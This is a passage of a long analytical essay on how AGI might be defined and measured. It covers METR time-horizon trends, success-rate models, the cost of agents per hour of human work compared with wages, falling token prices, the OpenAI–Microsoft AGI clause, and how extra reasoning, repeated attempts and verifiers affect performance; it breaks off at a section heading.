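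The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and on METR's newer tasks they have doubled about every three months since 2024. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. But Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, and that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

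In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so "a week" depends heavily on experts' guesses.

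### From half the time to four times in five

A customer usually wants work done more reliably than half the time. Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If the half-life is *h*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

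*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting *S* to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.322*h*. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, that failing any of them ruins the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts about three times. Huxiu reported a much larger gap for Astra in September, with 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. These figures may belong to another AI model, since 12 hours is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and the November reports put Astra at about a week. Huxiu also describes the figures as the time Astra can work independently, which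 confuses how long a human would take with how long the AI runs.

Whichever model they describe, the figures would mean that an agent able to do half of all 12-hour tasks fails one in five 70-minute tasks. One explanation is that the risk of failure is highest early on and falls during the task. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that allows for this, replacing *t*/*h* in Ord's formula with (*t*/*h*)^*k*. When *k* is 1, the risk is constant, and when *k* is below 1, the risk appears to fall over time. Hamilton's values of *k* for leading models lie between 0.6 and 0.9, which would put the 80% horizon of a 12-hour model between 1.8 and 3.4 hours. An 80% horizon of 70 minutes would require a *k* of about 0.49. Ord has accepted Hamilton's result and now thinks that the failure rate probably declines during a task.

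The same curve could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its risk of failure never changes within a task, yet its overall 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 43 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that on METR's type of curve, an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon is compatible with a constant or even rising risk within every task. The 70-minute figure is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so it wouldn't show that the agent becomes more reliable during a task.

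Whether buying more reasoning helps an agent that succeeds half the time depends on why it fails. If it fails at random, four independent attempts give it a 94% chance of at least one success, and a verifier can pick out the right answer. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, extra attempts don't help. METR's data suggest that success depends heavily on the task. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one model on one task all gave the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. This fits the pattern METR found with GPT-5.

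Experiments that vary the length of one kind of task avoid the mixture problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models and found that success fell geometrically with length in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, as Ord's original model predicts. In most of the others, success held up until a critical length and then dropped sharply. In Zhao's own experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. If this holds more generally, a 16-hour task can be harder than two 8-hour tasks done one after the other.

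People, like machines, can have a wide gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. Zhao gives Hamilton's value of *k* for humans as about 0.37, which would make their 80% horizon roughly a twentieth of their 50% horizon. Part of this gap may arise because METR's human results combine people of different abilities. Even so, an expert who succeeds on a long task won't necessarily succeed on every short one.

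### Does a long horizon show breadth?

Ngo's definition of AGI covers most cognitive tasks, but METR's results come mainly from software, so a model with a 12-hour horizon isn't necessarily a 12-hour AGI. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software could have a horizon 100 times shorter, about seven minutes, in another field.

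Longer tasks may require a wider range of abilities. Someone who founds a company or runs a large project has to plan, learn, negotiate and notice mistakes, so a machine that did month-long jobs of this kind would need these abilities too. But METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The tasks don't involve working with colleagues, adapting to changing goals or knowing how a particular workplace operates. METR compares its human times with those of a new hire, not an employee who already knows the project.

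METR tested some of what was missing in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Because there were only a few such tasks, the results are better evidence that models are weak in these areas than of how fast they are improving.

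Other comparisons also show that ability in one field is a poor guide to ability in another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software it scored 164 against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch tried six newer models on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

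Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do, even in technical work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results for comparable models were 33 and 41 times longer. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam inferred those longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index. Also, some of the tasks that staff give a model may be impossible, whereas people had completed many of METR's tasks. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

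### A job the machine hasn't seen before

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, in which the work is varied as well as long. A judge designs several days of work for either a machine or a skilled professional. Either one gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. In Ng's example, the worker trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, receiving feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

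Ng wants the judge to keep the job secret until the test begins, because companies tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly. The judge can choose any job, much as the team in the second phase of Legg's test can search for anything the machine can't do. The training period also tests some of the learning that Ngo's clock leaves out, because a machine that couldn't learn from feedback would keep making the same mistakes.

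Success at one job would still show little breadth, and Ng doesn't say how many jobs a machine must pass. A system built for customer service might do well in a call centre and fail at bookkeeping. Judges would need to test the machine on a wide range of jobs and agree in advance how many failures to allow.

The test limits running time in some jobs, since a caller won't wait an hour for each reply. It would set no such limit on a research task due at the end of the week. Ng doesn't limit spending in either case, so a company could pass by running a thousand copies of a model on one job, even if they cost many times a professional's wage.

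## Definitions tied to work and price

A machine that passed Ng's test at enormous cost would be able to do the job, but few employers would pay for it. "AI can do this work" can mean three things. As a capability claim, it means that a machine can do the work at some price, however high. As a wage claim, it means that the machine costs no more than the person who would otherwise do the work, so the cost ratio (the cost of the run divided by the human's pay) is at most 1. As an adoption claim, it means that the machine is cheap enough for wide use.

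A cost ratio below 1 doesn't guarantee wide use, because the price of a run leaves out the cost of checking and mistakes. Suppose a person charges $120 for a task, a run costs $60, and half of all runs succeed. An employer then needs two runs on average for each success, which cost $120, the same as the person. If checking each result takes $30 worth of someone's time, each success costs $180. Mistakes that nobody catches can cost more. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco and lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving leave indiscriminately.

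Wide use of AI doesn't prove a wage claim about whole jobs either. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. That could easily happen if AI took over only parts of people's jobs.

### Most work, or every task

OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "outperform" takes cost into account. Read plainly, the word refers only to capability, so a system that drafted better contracts than any lawyer would outperform lawyers even if each contract cost a million dollars. But "outperform" can also mean giving better value for money, and by that measure an employer might say the system performed far worse.

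"Most" is unclear too, since work can be counted in hours or in pay. Suppose everyone in an economy works the same hours, but ten million people earn $30,000 a year at one kind of work and one million earn $400,000 at another. The smaller group does 9% of the work by hours and 57% by pay. A machine that outperformed only that group would qualify as AGI if work were counted by pay, but would fall far short if it were counted by hours.

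Counting work by pay is also a problem because automation changes what people pay. If a machine did bookkeeping for pennies, customers would soon pay little for bookkeeping, and its share of economically valuable work would shrink. Work that only humans could do would make up more of the total after every advance, so a machine could keep improving without ever doing "most" of it. An evaluator could avoid this by using wages from a fixed year before the machines arrived.

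AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers about the field's future, asks about high-level machine intelligence instead of AGI. Its definition requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition therefore depends on wages, and it is very demanding because machines would not meet it if people remained cheaper at even one task. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them.

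Small changes in wording can greatly change the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. Both questions required machines to be cheaper than people, so the price condition can't be the reason for the gap.

| Definition | What the machine must do | Claim about price |
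|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Capability, on the plain reading |
| AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Wage |
| "Replacement AI" (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost all tasks, more effectively and affordably than people | Wage |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Capability |
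| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Several days of unfamiliar work, as well as a skilled professional | Capability |

A wage claim is hard to apply to the long runs that prove famous conjectures. An unsolved conjecture has no human completion time and therefore no human cost, so the cost ratio can't be calculated.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it started offering investors limited returns, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and another $10 billion in January 2023. In return, it received exclusive commercial rights to OpenAI's models and a share of the revenue. This account is based on Huxiu's history of the deal, which estimates that Microsoft took in about $30 billion from the partnership between 2023 and 2025, mostly from selling computing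 power.

OpenAI insisted on an exception under which Microsoft would immediately lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. This was meant to keep AGI from becoming one company's private property. But according to Huxiu, the contract never clearly defined AGI.

The 2023 investment reportedly added a profit test, under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's systems could generate around $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check a profit, and a company would normally need many customers to earn that much, so the test comes close to an adoption claim. It is a poor test of intelligence, because a company can earn that much without AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. Competition could also prevent a company with a real AGI from passing. Phillips (2026),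 in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes part of this year's plunge in token prices to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies built AGI and kept undercutting each other, they might both fall short of $100 billion.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, and the new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 the two companies said jointly that the contract's definition and procedure had not changed. Two months later they removed the terms triggered by an AGI declaration. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

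Under the original clause, the board that could declare AGI led a company that stood to gain from declaring it early, while Microsoft stood to gain from delay. The panel of independent experts reduced this conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed a clear definition of AGI. Because the term is so vague, the result might have depended on who was chosen for the panel.

The change in April also affects how much weight Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" deserves. A formal declaration in March would have gone to the panel and could have led to Microsoft losing its rights. In September it would have had no effect on the contract, as Brockman pointed out when he called AGI a spiritual concept. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the timing, because companies have many commercial reasons to drop a clause. This is sensible, but a claim that has no consequences for the speaker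 is still weaker evidence than one that has to pass a review.

OpenAI has also made AGI less prominent in its principles. heise online reports that the version Altman published in April 2026 deals more with present problems than the 2018 charter did. In the 2026 version, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change.

Companies that sell AI benefit from a low bar for AGI. Musser observes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after every advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to erase it. Huxiu goes further and complains that every serious definition comes from people who are building the systems, so they are judging their own work. This is too sweeping, since Marcus and Bengio helped write one of the most detailed definitions and neither works for a company that sells large models. However,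 their definition has never been used to decide who owns a technology.

### What an agent charges for an hour of human work

Researchers disagree about whether today's agents satisfy a wage claim, even for the software tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked how much agents cost per hour of work, measured by how long the work would take a person, as in METR's horizons. If agents could do tasks three times as long each year and each task cost three times as much, they would stay equally competitive with people. If costs grew faster, the newest agents would become less and less economical. Ord compares such progress to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

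METR wants to find each model's best performance, so it keeps the model running until extra tokens stop helping, and sometimes long afterwards. Ord therefore could not simply rely on METR's bills, and instead used a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's 50% time horizon rises as METR raises the spending limit per task. It also includes human software engineers, at about $120 an hour.

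Ord looked for two points on each model's curve: the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its sweet spot and $13 at the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. A task of that length would therefore cost $525 with o3, which would fail half the time, and $180 with a person.

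Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical uses will lag further and further behind METR's trend. He also lists serious weaknesses in the evidence. The chart covers few models, and he did not plot costs against release dates or fit a trend. METR also appears to have estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older and very expensive model, so Ord suspects the true figures could be several times lower.

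A critic of this analysis used METR's records of individual runs instead. For each model, the critic selected successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The critic multiplied the tokens in each run by the model's token price, then divided the result by METR's figure for the human cost of the task. For current leading models, a run typically cost about 3% as much as the human work, or $3.60 for a task that would earn an engineer $120. The ratio did not trend upward from older models to newer ones.

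The results differ so much because Ord's method uses a spending limit and the critic's uses actual spending. Raising the limit above $10 lets GPT-5 finish some tasks that take people four to 16 hours. Because METR fits one curve to all its tasks, these extra successes lengthen the 50% horizon, even though it is much shorter than four hours. Ord's method then divides a limit high enough for the longest of these tasks by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of only $1.29. Across the models the critic examined, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of such runs.

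A customer can use Ord's number to decide how high to set the limit to get the full horizon that METR reports, but not to estimate what an ordinary task will cost. A wage claim is about the cost of tasks, so the critic's method is better for assessing it.

The 3% figure has its own weaknesses. A model may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for it, so its successes aren't a fair sample of all tasks of that length. Counting failed runs raised the median noticeably for o1 and o3 but changed it little for most other models. METR recorded only the total number of tokens for most runs, so the critic assumed that models read about as many as they wrote. The harness also varied between models, which affects how many tokens they use.

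These problems affect the level of the horizons more than their trend. In a further check, the critic counted a run as a success only if it cost less than a fixed fraction of human pay. Horizons still doubled about every three months, whether the limit was a quarter of human pay or one thirty-second. If progress had come from higher spending relative to wages, a tight limit should have slowed it considerably.

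Even so, a low price per run leaves out the cost of checking the result. Unlike most office work, METR's tasks come with automatic scoring. If an engineer would earn $240 for a two-hour task, a run at 3% of that costs $7.20. Having the engineer check the result for 12 minutes costs another $24, more than three times the price of the run. The employer would still save money, but a further fall in token prices would make little difference.

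### Bigger tasks or more spending per task

AI bills can rise because models are doing bigger jobs or because they are spending more on jobs of the same size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that only the second makes models less competitive with people, since a person also costs eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. In the essay's example, which uses invented data, a model's cost at first rises in step with the length of the task, so the ratio of its cost to a person's stays constant. Beyond some length, each further gain becomes more expensive. A better model can move that point towards longer tasks without raising the ratio.

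Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, and the critic's results support that. But it thought that some of the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad were an exception, and probably came from using much more computation relative to human cost. When a program can check the answer, as with formal proofs, extra computation can keep helping, though at a poor rate of return. The essay suggests that in some such fields, eight times the computation might double the time horizon. At that rate, going from one-hour to eight-hour problems takes 512 times the computation, while a person's pay goes up only eightfold, so the cost of computation relative to pay rises 64-fold. Agents could therefore be getting no more expensive relative to people on ordinary software tasks while record-setting runs in mathematics become much more expensive.

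METR (2026) has since discussed ways of including expenditure in a score. One is to subtract the cost of a result from its value. Unlike Goertzel's ratio, this doesn't let a system score well by spending little and failing. But somebody must put a price on the result, and for a new theorem that price is mostly guesswork.

### Why a verdict on price needs a date

Ord compared models at their most expensive, since each was among the best available when it came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to related work by Ord that a given level of ability quickly becomes cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third of what it had been.

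Estimates of the general trend vary enormously because they measure different things:

| What the figure tracks | Source | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the same model | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% cheaper |
| List price per token for a given ability, across the market | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% cheaper |
| Cost of reaching a given benchmark score with the most economical models | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
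| Cost of running the best model on a benchmark | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times dearer |

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens that models used on tests of science, mathematics and programming, and multiplied them by the prices of the time. The price of reaching a given score can fall while the price of setting a record rises. For example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The price of a given score fell fastest for the most capable models on the science test, by a factor of about 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the weakest. The programming data were too sparse to show whether the price fell at all.

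*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and a scale of ability based on benchmark scores. The price of a given ability fell almost entirely because better models arrived at similar prices, rather than because sellers cut the prices of existing ones. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, although the token counts for that analysis came from a single measurement late in the period.

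Epoch AI gives a far higher figure, a 13-fold fall each year in the lowest cost of completing a task at a given level. Zhu's main index instead covers the whole market, including models that are poor value. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that token prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The cheapest method matters most for deciding whether machines can do some kind of work for less than a human wage, since one affordable system is enough.

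What customers pay can also change faster than list prices. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the effective price companies pay for tokens fell 41% in the six months after March, according to the payments company Ramp. Some of that drop may come from companies switching to cheaper models. Ramp's lead economist told Phillips that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of work, and that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending fastest. Over a longer period, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and less than 50 cents in early 2026.

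Ord's figure for o3 is $350 an hour, compared with a human wage of $120. If that figure is right and the cost of o3's level of ability falls between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, a machine would match the human wage within five to eight months. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, it would take just over two years. If the only change is the 7% annual fall in the price of an existing model, o3 itself would take about 15 years. Machines could therefore do this work for a human wage long before o3 could.

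A seller can also change whether a model meets a wage-based definition in a day, by changing its price. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025. A cut of that size would reduce $350 an hour to $70, taking a model from far above an engineer's wage to well below it without changing its weights or abilities. The wage matters as much as the price. An agent that costs $13 an hour is much cheaper than an American engineer but more expensive than someone who earns $8. A claim that a model costs less than a human worker should therefore specify where the worker is, as well as the date of the comparison.

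Once a machine has done a task, it remains true that a machine can do it, but it may not remain true that the machine costs less than a human worker. Computing could get more expensive or wages could fall, and widespread automation could itself push wages down. For example, translators who compete with a cheap machine may have to lower their rates until the machine is no longer cheaper, even though it still translates just as well.

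### Intelligence or the market for chips?

The price of a run depends on more than the model. Phillips reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell, which left the industry further from covering its costs. If investors are subsidizing runs, a machine may look cheaper than a worker only because of the subsidy. Without the subsidy, the machine could fail a wage test without becoming any less capable.

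Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in prices comes from better AI. They looked separately at open-weight models because anyone may run them, which leaves sellers little room for a large profit margin. On the science test, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year for these models and 5.3-fold for all models, which suggests that shrinking margins contributed a factor of about 1.2. Cheaper hardware contributed about 1.4. The rest of the 5.3-fold fall, a factor of about 3.2, came from getting the same score with less computation. The uncertainty is large, and open-weight models may have improved at a different rate from other models, but better methods seem to have mattered more than cheaper hardware.

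Needing less computation for the same result is arguably a property of the AI itself, and researchers such as Bach would count it towards intelligence. The price of chips is not a property of the AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Under a definition with a wage condition, a system could have become AGI during that switch because new chips were available, without any change to the system itself.

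An evaluator could remove the effect of chip prices by limiting the number of operations a system may perform. Choosing the limit is hard because estimates of how much computation a human brain does differ by several orders of magnitude. Wages are easier to look up, and for some purposes they are the relevant measure. An employer deciding whether to hire people or buy tokens needs to know the price, as does a government trying to predict unemployment, but neither needs to know how much of that price reflects intelligence.

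A definition of intelligence could exclude absurd spending by setting a loose price limit, such as a hundred times human pay. A doubling in chip prices would then affect only systems already near the limit. But if prices keep falling, few systems would stay excluded for long. At a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, a machine that can do a job for a hundred times a worker's pay would match that pay in two to three years. Epoch AI warns that the fall may slow, partly because models below a certain size may not be able to work well as general agents. Cheap models that imitate larger ones also tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so matching a worker's pay could take much longer for work that benchmarks represent badly.

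## What longer reasoning adds to a fixed model

A customer can't change a model's weights, so any improvement from extra spending has to come from the computation the model does while it works on the task. How much that computation helps varies widely, so the price of a run doesn't show what the extra spending achieved. More computation can let a model find a proof it would otherwise have missed, but it may do almost nothing for a model that has miscounted the mugs in a photograph.

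### Ways to spend more on one task

The most direct way to use more computation on a fixed model is to let it write a longer chain of reasoning. Each token can draw on all the earlier ones, so the model can find an early mistake and correct it later. This is slow because the model has to write tokens one at a time. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a single chain of 20 million tokens takes about 2.3 days.

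To save time, a customer can divide the same 20 million tokens among 300 copies of the model and have 300 answers in about 11 minutes. But the copies work independently, so if one finds a useful lemma, the other 299 can't use it. Somebody also has to pick the right answer out of the 300.

An agent spends the money in steps and notes what it learns from each one. By running programs or looking up papers, it can obtain information that no amount of reasoning would supply. It also depends heavily on its harness, the software around the model. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a modest model can become a powerful agent in this way, and that the capability then lies as much in the harness as in the model. In a large run, an agent can combine all these methods by starting many copies, letting each reason at length and collecting the results in shared notes.

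Ansari discusses the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold ignores computation after training. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and they leave out the cost of inference. Unlike training, inference has to be paid for on every task. If each task needed an extra 10^20 operations, about a million tasks would use up the saving in training.

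### Why written steps help

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another. The number of layers therefore limits how many consecutive operations the network can perform before producing the next token, however hard the question is.

Suppose a model must work out the result of a short computer program after 1,000 steps, where each step depends on the result of the one before. Some programs have shortcuts, but complexity theorists generally believe that no shortcut works for all of them, so a network of fixed depth will fail once the program runs for long enough. If the model writes down the program's state after every step, it needs to work out only one step at a time. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can start from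 the state the model has just written. A network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that idealised transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the length of the question. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only a class of problems that most theorists believe is much smaller.

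The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It also doesn't make exhaustive search practical. Because it describes what happens as problems grow without limit, it can't be used to predict how much a particular network can do in one pass on problems of ordinary size.

### What Astra can do without writing anything

A group of researchers tested GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out any reasoning. In 31 sets of questions, Astra had to answer each question immediately with a single token. Six more sets required longer answers but still allowed no working. The researchers compared Astra's results with how long people need for the same questions and calculated a time horizon, much as METR does for agents. The researchers' best guess is that Astra has a 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning. The same method had given 3 minutes for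 GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

The estimate for Astra relies on a large assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and too few of the remaining tasks were long enough to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit gave 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that began at 13 minutes and had no useful upper bound. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

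A critic replied that Astra might succeed on half or more of real tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the data show only that its horizon is above 8 minutes. When the researchers varied the number and length of the imaginary tasks, their median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Astra is reliable only on much easier questions. Its 80% horizon, with the imaginary tasks included, is about 90 seconds.

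In METR's tests, the best recent models have a time horizon of about a working week when they can reason and use tools. If that means 40 hours, it is 60 to 160 times as long as Astra's horizon without written reasoning. This ratio is only a rough measure of what deliberation contributes, because METR's tasks are mostly software projects, while the other tests are mostly puzzles and short questions, and some of METR's figure comes from the tools. Kinniment and colleagues also say that recent models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

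The results on individual tests show more clearly what Astra can do in its head:

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number grids with sums) | 3% | 15% |

In a chain of lookups, the answer to each lookup determines the next one. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, so its network is evidently deep enough for ten consecutive steps. It was much weaker at sudoku and KenKen, where a person typically enters a number, follows the consequences and goes back if they lead to a contradiction. The theory predicts this weakness, because this kind of search takes many steps that depend on one another.

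The ARC-AGI-1 result is striking because reaching 87.5% with o3 cost $4,560 per puzzle less than two years earlier. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Astra had to produce only one token per question while o3 had to produce whole grids, and Astra may have trained on many similar puzzles. Even so, a later model can apparently do in one pass much of what an earlier one had to reason through at length. The amount of reasoning a task requires therefore depends on both the task and the model.

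The researchers also tested whether extra tokens help when they contain no reasoning, by ending each question with a string of numbers counting up from 1. With 500 of these filler tokens, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, although it wrote no working, visible or hidden. Filler made no difference on the chains of lookups and several other tests, and ten filler tokens lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning by 14 points. Filler gives the network more places to compute in parallel, but it doesn't let the network feed a result back in and start another pass. Some of the benefit of a long chain of reasoning may therefore come from having more tokens, regardless of their content.

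### Repeated attempts and the need for a verifier

Independent attempts are the easiest kind of extra spending to analyse. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each try, it fails *k* tries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one try is right is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 300, this comes to 95%. If *p* is zero, it stays at zero however large *k* becomes. For small values of *p*, the number of tries needed for a 95% chance is about 3/*p*, so a problem ten times as hard costs ten times as much:

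| Chance of success per try | Tries for a 95% chance | Cost at $10 per try |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $290 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $299,560 |

The customer doesn't know *p* in advance. After 300 failures, the customer can reasonably conclude that *p* is probably below 1%, but can't tell whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. *p* is rarely zero, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. But it can still be too small for success to be practical, as with exhaustive search.

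The value of *p* also varies from problem to problem. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open model attempt a set of real software repairs up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% within 250. If every repair had a 15.9% chance per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model must therefore have had almost no chance on many of the 44% it never solved, and another 250 attempts would probably have added little.

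All these calculations give the chance that at least one answer is right. To find a right answer, the customer needs a verifier, a procedure that tells whether an answer is right. With *p* = 1%, about three of 300 answers are right, but a customer who picks one at random still has only a 1% chance of getting a right one, the same as with a single attempt.

A customer without a verifier can sample many answers and choose the most common one, a method called voting. This works if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and makes a different mistake each time, the right answer will win easily. But if it is right 1% of the time and makes the same mistake 5% of the time, the vote will favour the mistake, and extra attempts will make that result more certain. Brown and colleagues found that the results of voting and automatic scoring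 stopped improving after several hundred samples, even though the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples kept rising.

A verifier that makes mistakes can also undo the benefit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right on 1% of its tries, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right on only 0.01%, about 99% are wrong. Running the model for longer doesn't change these proportions, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same ratio as before. Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers, which helps explain why mathematics is such a favourable case. A proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, so even a success rate of one in a million would be usable.

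Verifiers are even more useful when they can check part of a solution. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, which amounts to more than 10,000 steps. If the model can check each step before going on to the next, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. An agent gets this advantage when it tests its code as it goes, or proves one lemma at a time and saves it, but independent copies that submit only finished answers do not.

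### Where more reasoning helps less

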